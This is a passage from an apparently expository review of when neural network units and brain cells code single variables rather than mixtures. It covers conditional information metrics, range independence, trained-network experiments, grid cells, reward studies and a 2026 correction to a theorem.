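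Conditioning also detects some mixing that plain mutual information misses. Suppose the two sources are independent and a unit is active when exactly one of "cup" and "left" is true. Its activity alone gives no information about the object or the side, but if you know the side, you can infer the object from the activity. Information that appears only when variables are combined is called *synergy*. The plain InfoM of this unit is undefined because both of its C values are zero, while the conditional version correctly shows an even mixture.

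Ordinary mutual information counts every relationship between a unit and a source, including some that a linear readout cannot use, such as the link between a symmetric source and its square. Dorrell and colleagues therefore use a linear version of the score for networks whose outputs are linear readouts of the sources. This version replaces each entropy with the smallest prediction loss that a linear or logistic regression can reach, and otherwise follows the same steps.

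One of those steps needs care. Both versions obtain the conditional information by subtraction:

I(z_j; s_i | s_−i) = I(z_j; s) − I(z_j; s_−i)

The linear version removes the leaked information only if its regression models how the sources depend on one another. If the regression predicted each source separately, the terms for the other sources would cancel, leaving only the unconditional information.

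Dorrell and colleagues also needed a scale for the dependence among the sources, because their experiments change the data in several different ways. They used the *normalised source multiinformation*:

NSI = (Σ H(s_i) − H(s)) / (Σ H(s_i) − max_i H(s_i))

The numerator is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which for two sources is their mutual information. The NSI is 0 for independent sources and 1 if a single source determines all the others. It is 0.53 for the correlated pictures and 0.23 for the dataset without cups on the right, although only the second has an empty corner. An experimenter can therefore hold the NSI constant, remove corners from one dataset but not another, and see whether the NSI or the missing corners matter for modularity.

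### When the other sources determine a source

If every cup is on the left and every shoe is on the right, knowing the side leaves no uncertainty about the object. The divisor in conditional InfoM is then zero, so the score is undefined. No other metric can distinguish a unit for "cup" from a unit for "left" either, because the two have identical activity in every picture. Distinguishing them would require a picture of a cup on the right or a shoe on the left.

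Near this limit, the score is still defined, but whether the unit counts as modular depends on very few examples. At a correlation of 0.99, only five pictures in a thousand break the rule, and the remaining uncertainty about the object is 0.05 bits.

Several sources together can also determine another. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so any three determine the fourth and all four divisors are zero. As in the what-where task, whether a unit counts as modular then depends on which sources are listed. A unit that follows the voltage is mixed if the list contains only temperature and current.

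Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, avoid the zero divisor by conditioning on the unit's own source instead of on the others. They call a unit *minimal* if, once its own source is known, its activity reveals nothing more about the input. Their score is the share of the unit's information that its best source accounts for:

minimality = max_i I(z_j; s_i) / I(z_j; x)

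where *x* is the whole input. The cup unit scores 1 at any correlation. The score also works for some jointly determined sources. If s₃ is the product of two independent sources that are each −1 or 1, a unit for s₃ scores 1 and the score assigns it to s₃, while conditional InfoM is undefined.

The drawback is that mixed units score better as the correlation rises. The unit for "cup" plus "left" has a minimality of 0.33 if the two are independent, 0.66 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.96 at 0.99. Almudévar and Ortega want this behaviour, arguing that a second source contaminates a unit very little if the first source already predicts the second. It is less desirable for deciding whether deleting a unit will have side effects, because the unit still depends on both sources.

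In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) test whether each unit is independent of each source given all the other sources. They keep the conditioning used by Dorrell and colleagues but replace the measure of how much information is shared with a yes/no test. Their score, T-MEX, counts the disagreements between the test results and the expected pattern. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the T-MEX result for a perfectly modular code did not change with the correlation.

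Running many tests produces false alarms, though. If 100 modular units are tested against five sources each, 400 of the 500 pairs should show no dependence. At the usual 5% error rate, about 20 of those 400 will appear dependent anyway, so up to 20 modular units will look mixed. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same examples.

Researchers can avoid this problem when they control the data. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains networks on correlated data and measures disentanglement on test data without that correlation. With computer-generated images, the test set can include combinations of variable values that never occurred in training. However, a unit's response to those combinations depends on how the network extrapolates, which the theorems do not cover.

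### How much data the scores need

Conditional InfoM works only for discrete sources, because Dorrell and colleagues did not have a reliable way to condition on several continuous ones. Binning a continuous source leaves some variation within each bin, which a correlated source may still predict. If position and speed are correlated, for example, a unit that codes only position can appear to carry extra information about speed.

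Conditioning on many sources also spreads the data thinly. Ten sources with five values each have almost ten million combinations. Estimated information is rarely exactly zero, so small errors add up. If a modular unit has a C of 1 for its own source and a spurious 0.02 for each of nine others, its InfoM is 0.83 instead of 1.

Joshi and colleagues found that, with five sources, InfoM and the MIG gave no result from 50 examples and needed about 500 for trustworthy estimates. The mean correlation coefficient becomes stable with fewer examples, but it can easily be high by chance when there are many units to choose from. Random activity scored 0.83 when there were half as many units as examples and as many sources as units. Researchers who study language models often have thousands of units and only a few hundred labelled examples.

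### A variable missing from the list

All of these scores assume that the analyst has listed every source. Dorrell and colleagues simulated what happens when some are left out. They trained a linear recurrent network, whose hidden activity at each step feeds into the next, to report the direction and distance to three objects while an agent moved through many rooms. The objects lay at random positions in half of the rooms and clustered along a line in the other half. Their positions were therefore correlated but range independent, and the units were modular, as the theory predicts. Each unit carried information about only one object's position, given the positions of the other two.

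The researchers then analysed the same units as if they knew of only two of the objects. The units for the third object now looked mixed, because its position was correlated with the positions of the other two and the analysis could no longer condition on it.

A calculation with the cup and shoe pictures shows how large this error can be. Suppose two photographers took equal numbers of pictures. The first shows a cup 90% of the time and, independently, places the object on the left 90% of the time. The second shows a shoe 90% of the time and, independently, places the object on the right 90% of the time. If the analyst does not know about the photographers, a unit that codes only the photographer has a C of 0.31 for each of the two variables, object and side. Its conditional InfoM is then 0, the score of a completely mixed unit. Adding the photographer to the list of sources raises the unit's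 conditional InfoM to 1.

Researchers can check whether their list of variables is complete in a simulation, but not in an animal recording. Dorrell and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain some, but not all, of the mixed selectivity in recordings of navigating animals.

### Overlapping labels in mouse recordings

In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) estimated how much apparent mixed selectivity in the mouse hippocampus comes from correlations between behavioural variables. They used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein makes active neurons brighter. Sixteen mice explored an arena with four objects for about ten minutes on each of four days. The researchers tested whether each neuron's activity was related to each of 17 variables, including position, speed, direction, rearing and contact with each object.

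The researchers counted each neuron once per session, which gave 30,105 observations. Of these, 25.8% were selective for at least one variable, and 1,480 appeared selective for two or more. After the researchers accounted for relations among the variables, 868 still did. The other 612 made up 41.4% of the observations that had appeared multi-selective, about 8% of all selective observations, and 2% of all observations.

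Most of the fall came from fixed rules for overlapping labels, and little came from conditioning. For instance, the researchers defined running as moving faster than five centimetres per second, so a neuron that responds to running will usually also pass the test for speed, and a rule then deletes the speed label. Position also determines whether the mouse is in a corner, so the zero-divisor problem arises again. The researchers kept the corner label only if the neuron's preferred place was in the corner, and merged it with the position label.

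The researchers calculated conditional information for the 260 pairs of related variables that the rules left. Both labels remained in 92.7% of the pairs, so conditioning removed a label in only about 19. The 41.4% therefore reflects overlap in the list of variables more than neurons that gain a second label from a separate but correlated behaviour.

The conditional step is also lenient. If two variables carry overlapping information about a neuron, one loses its label only if conditioning leaves it with less than a tenth of its information. To estimate how many false labels remain, Pospelov and colleagues combined the recorded behaviour with synthetic neurons that each had a single true selectivity. The procedure gave two or more labels to 4.5% of these neurons, compared with 11.2% of the real selective neurons. Some of the 868 are therefore probably false, but such errors cannot account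 for all of them.

The procedure compares variables two at a time and, like conditional InfoM, can correct only for the listed variables. The objects stayed in fixed places, so a neuron that responds near one of them may code the object, the place or both. Moving the objects between sessions would distinguish these possibilities.

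## Tests in trained nonlinear networks

The range theorem covers linear codes that recover the sources exactly. For nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues drew three looser predictions from it. Cutting a large piece from a corner of the data should make units mixed-selective, while a small enough cut should have no effect. Removing the same amount of data from elsewhere should cause less mixing. Correlating the sources while leaving the corners in place should also cause little mixing.

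The researchers tested these predictions by changing the data in several ways. They compared the results at equal normalised multiinformation to separate the effect of missing corners from that of dependence among the sources.

### What and where

In the what-where network, every pixel has its own weight to each of the 25 hidden units, so a unit could respond to any selection of the 81 pictures. The researchers trained the network from five random starts, for about 10,000 passes through the data. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and one for "where". Without these constraints, the network still solved the task, but each unit responded to both "what" and "where". The same difference appeared with the letter-like shapes.

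Dorrell and colleagues changed the nine-by-nine grid of "what" and "where" values in three ways:

- They removed pictures from one corner. One missing picture left the units modular, but mixed units appeared when more were missing.
- They removed pictures along both diagonals, starting in the middle. The units stayed modular even when the gaps reached all four corners.
- They added copies of pictures on a diagonal, which correlates the sources but keeps all 81 combinations.

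The linear theory also allows small gaps, so the second result need not be an exception, even though all four corner pictures are missing. The next table applies the theory's inequality to the grid. The triangles are the pictures closest to one corner.

| Change to the 81 pictures | Mutual information, in bits | Best linear code |
|---|---|---|
| One corner picture removed | 0.02 | Modular |
| Triangle of six removed at one corner | 0.09 | Modular |
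| Triangle of ten removed at one corner | 0.14 | Mixed |
| Three copies of each picture on one diagonal | 0.14 | Modular |
| Both diagonals removed, 17 pictures in all | 0.34 | Modular |

The third and fourth rows have the same mutual information but different best codes. The last row has more than twice as much, and its best code is still modular.

The trained networks followed this pattern, but only qualitatively. At equal mutual information, removing a corner of the joint distribution mixed the units more than adding correlation did. However, the networks seem to have started mixing with fewer pictures missing than the linear calculation predicts, and correlation caused some mixing where the theorem predicts none. The ReLU may be part of the reason, since it can set a unit's output to zero for some pictures without a large bias. The advantage of separate units also shrinks as the correlation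 grows, so training favors them less.

### Three sources and a nonlinear decoder

In the what-where network, the outputs are a linear function of the hidden units, as in the theorem. The second experiment dropped this restriction. An autoencoder received three numbers between 0 and 1, each with 21 possible values, and was trained to reproduce them through six hidden units. Its encoder and decoder were two-layer ReLU networks with 16 hidden units each. The loss penalised negative activity as heavily as reconstruction error, with a coefficient of 1. The penalties on activity and on the network's weights had coefficients of 0.01 and 0.0001.

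A nonlinear decoder can undo many kinds of mixing that a linear one can't, so the proof no longer applies, but the results were similar. Independent sources gave modular units. Removing the corners of the sources' joint distribution caused far more mixing than either removing data from the centre or adding correlation within the full range, again at equal multiinformation.

### Images and quantised latents

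For images, Dorrell and colleagues used the quantised latent autoencoder, which had scored best in the comparison by Hsu and colleagues. The encoder computes a number for each hidden unit, or latent. The network then replaces this number with the nearest entry in that latent's own list of learned values, called its codebook. For example, if a codebook contains 0.5 and 0.8, an encoder output of 0.62 becomes 0.5. The decoder reconstructs the image from these rounded numbers.

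Rounding complicates training because a small change to 0.62 usually leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training the encoder. Training therefore computes the encoder's updates as if rounding left its input unchanged. Two further loss terms pull the codebook entry towards the encoder's output and the output towards the entry. Strong weight decay applies to the encoder and decoder.

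The method resembles the biological constraints in three respects. First, quantisation gives single latents a special status, as nonnegativity does for single units. Two latents with ten values each allow a grid of 100 codes aligned with the latents' axes, and a rotated code would not fit this grid. Second, the short codebooks limit how much information each latent can carry, much as an activity cost confines the code to a small region. Third, the method's weight decay is the same as the weight cost. The method is not equivalent to the biological constraints, however, because quantised latents can be negative and have no activity cost. The range theorem therefore does not cover them, and Hsu and colleagues write that they do not understand why the method works as well as it does.

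They had tested it on Isaac3D, a set of realistic images of a robot and an object. Nine factors vary, including the robot's position, the object's shape and the direction of the light. These are the modularity scores:

| Method | Modularity score on Isaac3D |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder with nonnegativity and energy costs | 0.63 |
| Quantised latents | 0.78 |
| Quantised latents without weight decay | 0.66 |
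| Quantised latents with one shared codebook | 0.65 |

The effect of range is easier to test when a network scores high on complete data, because removing a corner has little visible effect on units that are already mixed. Dorrell and colleagues varied six of the nine factors, which gave 12,288 images, and trained a convolutional network with 12 latents of ten values each. Removing corners again had a larger effect than range-independent correlation or removing central data.

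This is the strongest evidence that the effect extends beyond simple inputs, because the network had to discover the factors from pixels without labels. However, Hsu and colleagues caution that such benchmarks may suit a method with discrete latents unusually well, because the factors are discrete and the images nearly free of noise.

### A student network trained on a teacher

The fourth experiment used recurrent networks, in which sources change over time. The researchers controlled the sources by using the activities of two hidden units in another recurrent network, the teacher. They trained a student network with 64 ReLU units to reproduce the teacher's two outputs from the same inputs. The teacher's outputs were rotated mixtures of its hidden activities, so the student never received the two sources separately.

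It was difficult to give the teacher's activity a chosen joint distribution without overriding its dynamics. At each time step, Dorrell and colleagues drew target activities from that distribution and calculated the inputs that would move the teacher to them. They assigned the targets across many parallel sequences so that each sequence had only a short way to move. This kept the inputs small, so the teacher's own dynamics still shaped each sequence.

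The student trained on 10,000 sequences, with penalties of 0.1 on squared activities and squared weights. *Don't Cut Corners* (2024), the first version of the work, reports only that students learned modular codes as long as range independence held. The revised version reports that the codes stayed modular under correlations that preserved the corners, but lost their modularity when the corners were removed. Making the corners sparser also reduced modularity, but more slowly.

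The third case differs from the exact theorem, under which a rare corner matters as much as a common one. It fits the earlier simulation in which a network that was allowed some error ignored a rare corner.

### Small networks with known sources

These experiments had two to six sources and at most 64 units in the layers examined. The researchers knew every source and chose the joint distribution, so they could remove an exact corner and condition on all the other sources when measuring modularity. Neither is possible in a network trained on text, because nobody has a complete list of the variables.

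The experimenters also chose the penalties. Ordinary training often includes weight decay but seldom an activity cost, and the what-where result shows that without the constraints, units can mix variables even when the data are complete. None of the four experiments establishes how strong the penalties must be in a large network, or how large a gap in the data such a network would tolerate.

### A cost derived from noise

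Noise in the units can also favour separate units. A biological neuron's response to the same input varies each time, usually more when the neuron is more active. In a Poisson process, a common model of firing, the variance equals the mean. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added random noise with variance σ²|h|^α^ to artificial units with activity *h*, where α is 0 for constant noise, 1 for Poisson-like noise and 2 for noise proportional to activity.

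The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The hidden units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative sums by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero. Training with constant noise produced mixed connections. When α was 1 or 2, every hidden layer split into four groups of units, each connected to one input and the output computed from it.

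The noise in a unit reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights, where it adds an expected squared error of σ² times the sum of the squared weights times |h|^α^. Qian and colleagues turned this into a penalty that needs no actual noise:

weighted-activity cost = Σ (sum of squared outgoing weights) × |h|^α^

where the outer sum runs over all the hidden units. When α is 0, the activity drops out and only a weight penalty remains. As with constant noise, this did not separate the inputs.

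When α = 2, a unit with activity 2 and outgoing weights 1 and 0.5 has a cost of (1² + 0.5²) × 2² = 5. Halving the activity and doubling the outgoing weights changes neither the output nor the cost. This cost therefore doesn't require a separate weight cost to stop the network from shrinking its activity, whereas the activity cost in the separation theorems does.

Qian and colleagues also tried a plain activity penalty, which produced groups but left some units permanently silent. Under the weighted penalty, a unit with very small outgoing weights is barely penalized, so it can become active again. *Dropout*, a standard training method that switches off random units, also produced modular connections. If it silences a unit with probability *p*, the mean squared disturbance is *p* times the squared activity, so it grows in the same way as noise with α = 2.

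Stronger noise produced clearer groups but larger errors, so the researchers chose a strength that roughly balanced the two. Because the four inputs in this task were independent, the results support separate units under a different cost but do not test the effect of missing corners.

### Early and late mixing

Some tasks require a network to combine its inputs. Qian and colleagues rotated two of the four variables by 45 degrees, either before or after applying the four nonlinear functions. When the rotation comes first, two of the functions take a weighted sum and a weighted difference of inputs 2 and 3. When it comes afterwards, two of the outputs combine the results of two functions.

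With the weighted-activity cost, the network mixed variables in only one layer of connections. For early mixing, the first layer had three groups, one of which combined inputs 2 and 3, and the later layers had four. For late mixing, all the hidden layers had four groups, and only the output connections combined them. This supports Whittington and colleagues' conjecture that each layer becomes as modular as its computation allows. With early mixing, a unit in a later layer can be modular for the sum of inputs 2 and 3 but mixed-selective for the inputs themselves.

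The number of distinct examples needed to find these groups grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to compare. If each input's range is divided into ten intervals and the network needs examples in every combination of intervals, there are 10,000 combinations for four inputs and 100 million for eight.

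### Generalising to unseen combinations

When there was enough data for separate groups to form, the network was also more robust to noise added after training than one trained with a weight penalty. A mixed network can produce the right output by cancelling the effects of irrelevant inputs, and noise disrupts this cancellation.

The researchers then tested whether separate groups help with input combinations missing from the training data. They built the separation into the network in advance and trained it with ordinary weight decay. Two inputs went through separate blocks of units before a shared part combined them. The target was a bell-shaped function of both inputs. They trained the network only on the two quadrants where the inputs have the same sign and tested it on the other two.

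The modular network's error was almost the same in the unseen quadrants as in the training quadrants, while fully connected networks did much worse on the unseen ones. Each block had learned to square its input, a step needed to compute the bell-shaped function. The result also held for randomly chosen wave functions. But in two or three of 20 runs on the bell-shaped task, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training quadrants and failed on the unseen ones.

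Built-in modules can therefore help a network generalise, but the experiment does not show that a network would form them from such incomplete data. For a linear autoencoder trained on the same two quadrants, the range inequality predicts mixed units, because its left side is 0.68 for the difference between the inputs, well below the 2 on the right. The missing combinations that make modules useful can also mean that training no longer favours them.

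## Grid cells and other brain recordings as tests

The researchers chose the sources and the penalties in the trained networks, but in an animal they control only the task and have to infer which variables the neurons code. Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues used the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain area that exchanges signals with the hippocampus, for their main biological test. It lies many synapses away from the senses, yet many of its neurons seem to code a single variable that a person can name.

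### Cells for place and cells for objects

A *grid cell* fires in many separate places, called firing fields, which form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Hafting and colleagues described these cells in 2005. In 2012 Stensola and colleagues showed that grid cells come in a small number of groups, called *grid modules*. The cells of one grid module have shifted copies of the same lattice, and each grid module has a different lattice. (A grid module is a group of cells, not a modular unit.)

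An *object-vector cell*, which Høydal and colleagues described in 2019, fires when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, wherever the object is. Grid cells and object-vector cells therefore look like modular units for two sources, the animal's position in the room and its position relative to an object.

### Two experiments on reward

Two studies in the same 2019 issue of *Science* tested whether rewards change the grid, and they seemed to disagree.

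Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, recorded from rats that learned where food was hidden. According to the study's supplement, *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goal* (2019), four rats searched a round board, 120 cm across, with 177 food wells. Each day the researchers hid food in three new, randomly chosen wells and gave the rat about 40 trials to find it. Before and after this training, the rat explored the board in a probe session without food.

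The researchers identified 56 grid cells, whose fields were about 35 cm apart. To compare the grid in the two probe sessions, they paired each field in the first session with the nearest one within 20 cm in the second. Many fields had moved towards the rewarded wells. Rats spend more time near a goal once they know where it is, so the researchers repeated the analysis with equal amounts of data from each part of the board. As another check, they modelled how each cell's firing depended on position, heading and speed in the first session, and used the model to simulate the second.

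*Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* (Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo, 2019) compared rats foraging freely for scattered food with rats that had to remember a rewarded location. According to the Simons Foundation's *Grid Cells Encode Both Meaning and Position* (2019), the grid lattice was oriented differently in the two tasks. Dorrell and colleagues interpret this as a rotated but purely spatial code, unlike that of the cells on the board, which mixed position with reward.

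The two experiments may differ only in degree. Butler and colleagues concluded that the maps had changed to include the reward location, and that the animal's position was easier to decode near it. A map that changes in this way depends to some extent on the reward.

### The 2022 explanation

Whittington and colleagues proposed that grid cells encode only position if position and reward are independent, and encode both otherwise. They noted that the rats whose grids warped had come to run from reward to reward along the same paths.

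They tested the idea in a model that had to predict three things at every location: the location itself, whether an object was there, and the best next move towards an object. The model also had to support *path integration*, which means working out a new position from the old one and the movement since. The researchers enforced this by requiring that each movement change the activity in a lawful way:

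z(x) = f(W_a z(x − a))

Here z(x) is the activity at location x, *a* is the movement that led there, W_a is the weight matrix for that movement, and f is the ReLU. The model had the usual penalties on activity and weights.

When the objects moved between contexts, the units split into two groups. One group had grid-like fields that the objects did not affect. The other resembled object-vector cells, because its fields moved with the objects and its units were silent when no objects were present. Without the ReLU, all the units formed a single group with many irregular fields. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid-like fields shifted to line up with them, as on the board.

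The simulation compares two extremes, objects that can be anywhere and objects that never move. Neither experiment matches the first extreme. Dorrell and colleagues point out that even in the study by Butler and colleagues, some regions were much more likely to hold a reward than others. Position and reward were dependent in both experiments, so a theorem that assumes independence cannot explain why the results differed.

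### All combinations or only some

The 2024 theorem requires only that the extreme combinations occur. Suppose an arena has nine squares, half of all rewards appear in one fixed square, and the other half appear in a random square. The fixed square then holds 56% of the rewards and each other square about 6%. Position and reward are strongly dependent, but every square sometimes holds a reward. If all the rewards came from the fixed square, eight of the nine combinations of a square with a reward would be missing.

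Dorrell and colleagues argue that this was the difference between the experiments. Butler and colleagues' rats alternated between foraging for randomly placed food and visiting specific rewarded locations, so any position could be rewarded. On the board, the rewarded wells stayed the same all day, so most combinations never occurred.

They tested this with a linear recurrent network that moved through many small rooms. Each room was a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges joined. At the start, the network received the reward's position relative to its own. After that it received only its movements (north, south, east or west), and at every step it had to report its position and its displacement from the reward. The reward was in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in the rest.

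Nine positions and nine displacements make 81 combinations. If every room has a fixed reward, each position allows only two displacements, so just 18 combinations occur. If even 1% of the rooms are random, all 81 occur, although each of the other 63 comes up only about once in 8,100 steps.

As the researchers raised the share of fixed rooms, the network kept separate units for position and displacement, and single units coded both only once every room was fixed. The theorem predicts the separation, because range independence guarantees separate units even for sources with several dimensions. It does not predict the mixing, because no exact condition exists for such sources. A switch this late also depends on learning the rare rooms accurately, so a network that tolerated errors in those rooms should start mixing earlier.

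Applying the result to rats also requires deciding what counts as the dataset. The rewarded wells changed daily, so over many days a reward could appear almost anywhere on the board. Three of the four rats also spent 15 to 20 minutes a day looking for scattered crumbs in a familiar arena, usually a plain disc of the same size and material. Pooling these experiences makes position and reward look range independent in both studies. Dorrell and colleagues pool the foraging and goal periods in one experiment but treat a single day on the board as a separate dataset. The brain may divide its experience this way, but the theory does not determine how long a period the code should be adapted to.

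### Why each grid module has its own cells

A second puzzle, about position alone, is why each grid module has its own cells when a population could code space with cells that each combine several lattices. Lykken, Kanter and colleagues report in *Functional independence of entorhinal grid cell modules enables remapping* that the modules also function independently of one another.

A lattice is a sum of waves across space, and different grid modules have waves of different frequency. In the theory, the sources are therefore waves, and the question is which pairs of waves leave corners empty. Consider a unit that adds a faster wave of strength δ to a slower one of strength 1:

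g(t) = cos(t) + δ cos(ωt + φ) + b

Here ω is the ratio of the two frequencies, φ shifts the faster wave, and b is the bias. Over a long run, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the mixed unit has the same variance as the two separate units combined, and only the biases differ. The separate units have squared biases of 1 and δ². Mixing saves energy only if the mixed unit's squared bias is below 1 + δ².

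The mixed unit needs its largest bias when both waves are low together. How often that happens depends on the ratio:

- If ω is irrational, the two waves drift past each other and come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. All the corners fill in, and the bias is 1 + δ.
- If ω is a whole number, the faster wave has the same value every time the slower one reaches its lowest point. With the right shift, that value is its peak. The two waves are then never lowest together, and for a weak faster wave the bias falls to 1 − δ.
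- If ω is another fraction, p/q in lowest terms, the faster wave passes through q evenly spaced phases at the low points of the slower one. It cannot be at its peak at all of them, and for q of 3 or more it is at least halfway to its lowest value at one of them.

The next table gives the squared biases for δ = 0.1, with the shift that most favours mixing.

| Ratio of frequencies | Mixed unit | Two separate units |
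|---|---|---|
| Irrational | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 4/3 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 3/2 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.01 |

Only the whole-number ratios favour mixing. At 3/2 the margin is very small, because the faster wave can be at zero at both kinds of low point of the slower wave. The faster wave is changing quickly there while the slower wave is nearly flat, so their sum still dips slightly lower just to one side.

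Dorrell and colleagues prove the result for irrational and whole-number ratios. For whole numbers, the shifts in their printed proof do not save energy, but the conclusion holds with the shift described above. For other fractions, they prove it only when φ = 0 and rely on simulations for the rest. The argument from evenly spaced phases covers every shift when q is at least 3. The bias must then be at least 1 + δ/2 and, by the same argument with the waves exchanged, at least δ + 1/2. For any δ, at least one of these is larger than √(1 + δ²).

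All of this assumes an infinitely long task and a weight penalty large enough to keep other frequencies out of the code. In a finite task, a ratio close to a whole number has the same effect as a whole number, and the longer the task, the closer the ratio has to be.

The researchers also trained recurrent networks with 16 units to produce pairs of waves. Units mixed the two frequencies when one was double the other, and separated them when the ratio was a different fraction or an irrational number. ReLU networks showed the same pattern on a harder task, producing waves at the sum and difference of two input frequencies.

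For grid cells, position takes the place of time. According to earlier theories, an efficient code for space uses frequencies that are not whole-number multiples of one another. Given such frequencies, the range argument explains why each frequency has its own cells. It does not explain where the frequencies come from. The proofs also cover only waves along one dimension, whereas a grid cell combines waves in several directions across a floor.

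### Could other cells do equally well?

Even if a code with separate cells is optimal, another code with different cells might be equally good. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues work out when no such alternative can exist.

The similarity between a population's activity in any two situations can be measured by multiplying each cell's two activities and adding up the products. In a large family of energy-saving problems, if there are enough cells, all the best codes for a given problem have the same similarities, so they can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the population's activity. A rotation usually changes every cell's response, but it is ruled out if it makes any activity negative.

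The theorem turns this into a condition on the shape of the data. Each situation is a point whose coordinates are the activities of the cells. The condition compares the convex hull of these points with ellipses that are centred on the mean activity and extend just far enough to reach zero activity for each cell. If the hull contains at least one such ellipse, at any tilt, and their boundaries touch only where the ellipse reaches zero for one of the cells, the only permitted rotations are those that reorder the cells. Every best code then contains the same set of responses. Dorrell and colleagues proved that the condition is sufficient and conjecture that it is also necessary.

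Two idealised grid cells from different grid modules passed the test unless the frequency of one lattice was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, a numerical search found a rotation that kept both activities nonnegative while changing what each cell responded to. The result agrees with the argument from energy use, but it is a calculation about model cells. It supports studying cells one at a time only if the brain's code is close to the optimum.

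### Memories in the prefrontal cortex

In the workshop paper *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* (2024), Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues applied the theory to working memory. In some recordings from the prefrontal cortex, activity for different remembered items lies in perpendicular sets of directions, but in others it does not. Dorrell and colleagues attribute this difference to the structure of the tasks.

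In a task where any item can follow any other, the first and second memories are range independent. A ban on repeats, like the one in the 2013 monkey experiment on mixed selectivity, removes some combinations. The account concerns directions in population activity, so finding the two memories coded along perpendicular directions would not show that each cell codes only one memory. The longer paper on range leaves this example out and uses the entorhinal recordings instead.

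### Entorhinal cells that mix variables

Many entorhinal neurons are less selective than the textbook grid cell, which responds only to position. In 2017 Hardcastle and colleagues reported neurons that respond to mixtures of position, heading and speed. An animal can face almost any direction at almost any place, so these variables should be close to range independent, and the theory seems to predict separate cells for them.

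Dorrell and colleagues reply that some of this mixing may come from variables missing from the analysis, as in their simulation with an unlisted third object. But they accept that cells tuned to both position and velocity are truly mixed, and that these cells help update the grid as the animal moves.

That concession limits the theory to what a population stores and passes on. To update its estimate of position, a network has to combine the previous position with the movement, and the theorem does not cover that computation. The simulations of rooms and rewards don't need cells for this step, because the model has a separate set of weights for each direction of movement. A brain presumably does need cells that combine position and movement.

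### Explanations after the fact

Both explanations of the reward experiments came after the results, and there were two results to explain. The experiments differed in much more than range, including the task and the number of rewards. The 2022 account also fitted both results until its authors looked more closely at where the rewards had been. Dorrell and colleagues write that their theory now covers all known results on whether grid cells mix, but they also acknowledge that experiments are clearly needed.

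Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete raised a more general doubt about network models of grid cells in 2022. They argued that networks trained on path integration rarely develop grid cells unless the modeller makes particular choices, such as the form of the target outputs. Their argument matters most for the 2022 simulation, which needed grid-like units to show them warping, and whose path-integration constraint itself encourages regular patterns.

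This objection applies less to the 2024 simulation with rooms, since that simulation does not depend on grid cells appearing. But a room with nine positions is too coarse to contain a lattice. The simulation shows units that begin to code both position and reward, which is only analogous to fields moving a few centimetres towards a food well.

### Recordings with moving rewards

A direct test would keep most rewards at fixed goals in one arena and vary only whether a few appear elsewhere. If the brain learns the rare cases accurately, a few scattered rewards should prevent the grid from warping. If it ignores them, the share of scattered rewards at which warping stops would indicate how much error the brain tolerates.

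Several experiments move the reward without varying range in this way. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, moved rewards in virtual reality to distinguish place coding from reward coding, and found hippocampal cells devoted to reward. Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, found separate populations in mice for approaching, consuming and leaving a reward. When the reward moved, all three populations shifted with it immediately. Both results fit the idea that moving the reward leads to separate cells, but neither study included a comparison with rewards that never moved.

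Other recordings fit less well. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* followed place cells, which fire at particular places, in 11 mice as the reward moved along a track. After a move, about 21% of these cells kept firing at the same place on the track, as a purely spatial code would. About 5% fired near the reward both before and after the move. Another 16% fired far from the reward but still changed where they fired, so they appear to depend on both place and reward.

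*Parahippocampal neurons encode task-relevant information for goal-directed navigation* is harder to reconcile with the theory. The animals ran back through the same sections of a maze after rewarded correct choices and after unrewarded errors, so every section occurred with both outcomes. Yet between 60% and 73% of the 565 recorded neurons, depending on the section, fired more after an error, and the spatial pattern of firing also changed. The animals may also have moved differently after an error, which could explain part of the effect. If it does not, these cells mix place and reward even though every combination of the two occurred.

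## The 2026 correction and extension

Neurons that mix place and reward, even where every combination of the two occurs, are evidence against the theory only if the theory covers them. Two results from 2026 changed what it covers. The theorist Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the 2022 proof, and the corrected theorem applies only to linear codes. *Convex Efficient Coding* then extended the linear theory to sources that are already mixed when they reach the network.

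### What the published theorem left out

Whittington and colleagues had a corrected version online by 20 October 2026. Their published Theorem 2 required a linear readout but did not require the activities to be linear in the sources.

It also lacked two smaller conditions. It required the readout norm to be finite but not fixed, so no code was optimal. It required activities to be strictly positive, although in the best codes some activities are exactly zero.

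The missing linearity matters most. Suppose a readout recovers a number u between −1 and 1 as the difference between two units' activities. Adding the same amount to both activities leaves the difference unchanged, so the output does not determine the activities. The published proof calculated them by inverting the readout weights, which leaves out any such added amount.

| u | Inverting the readout | Linear code | Rectified pair |
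|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
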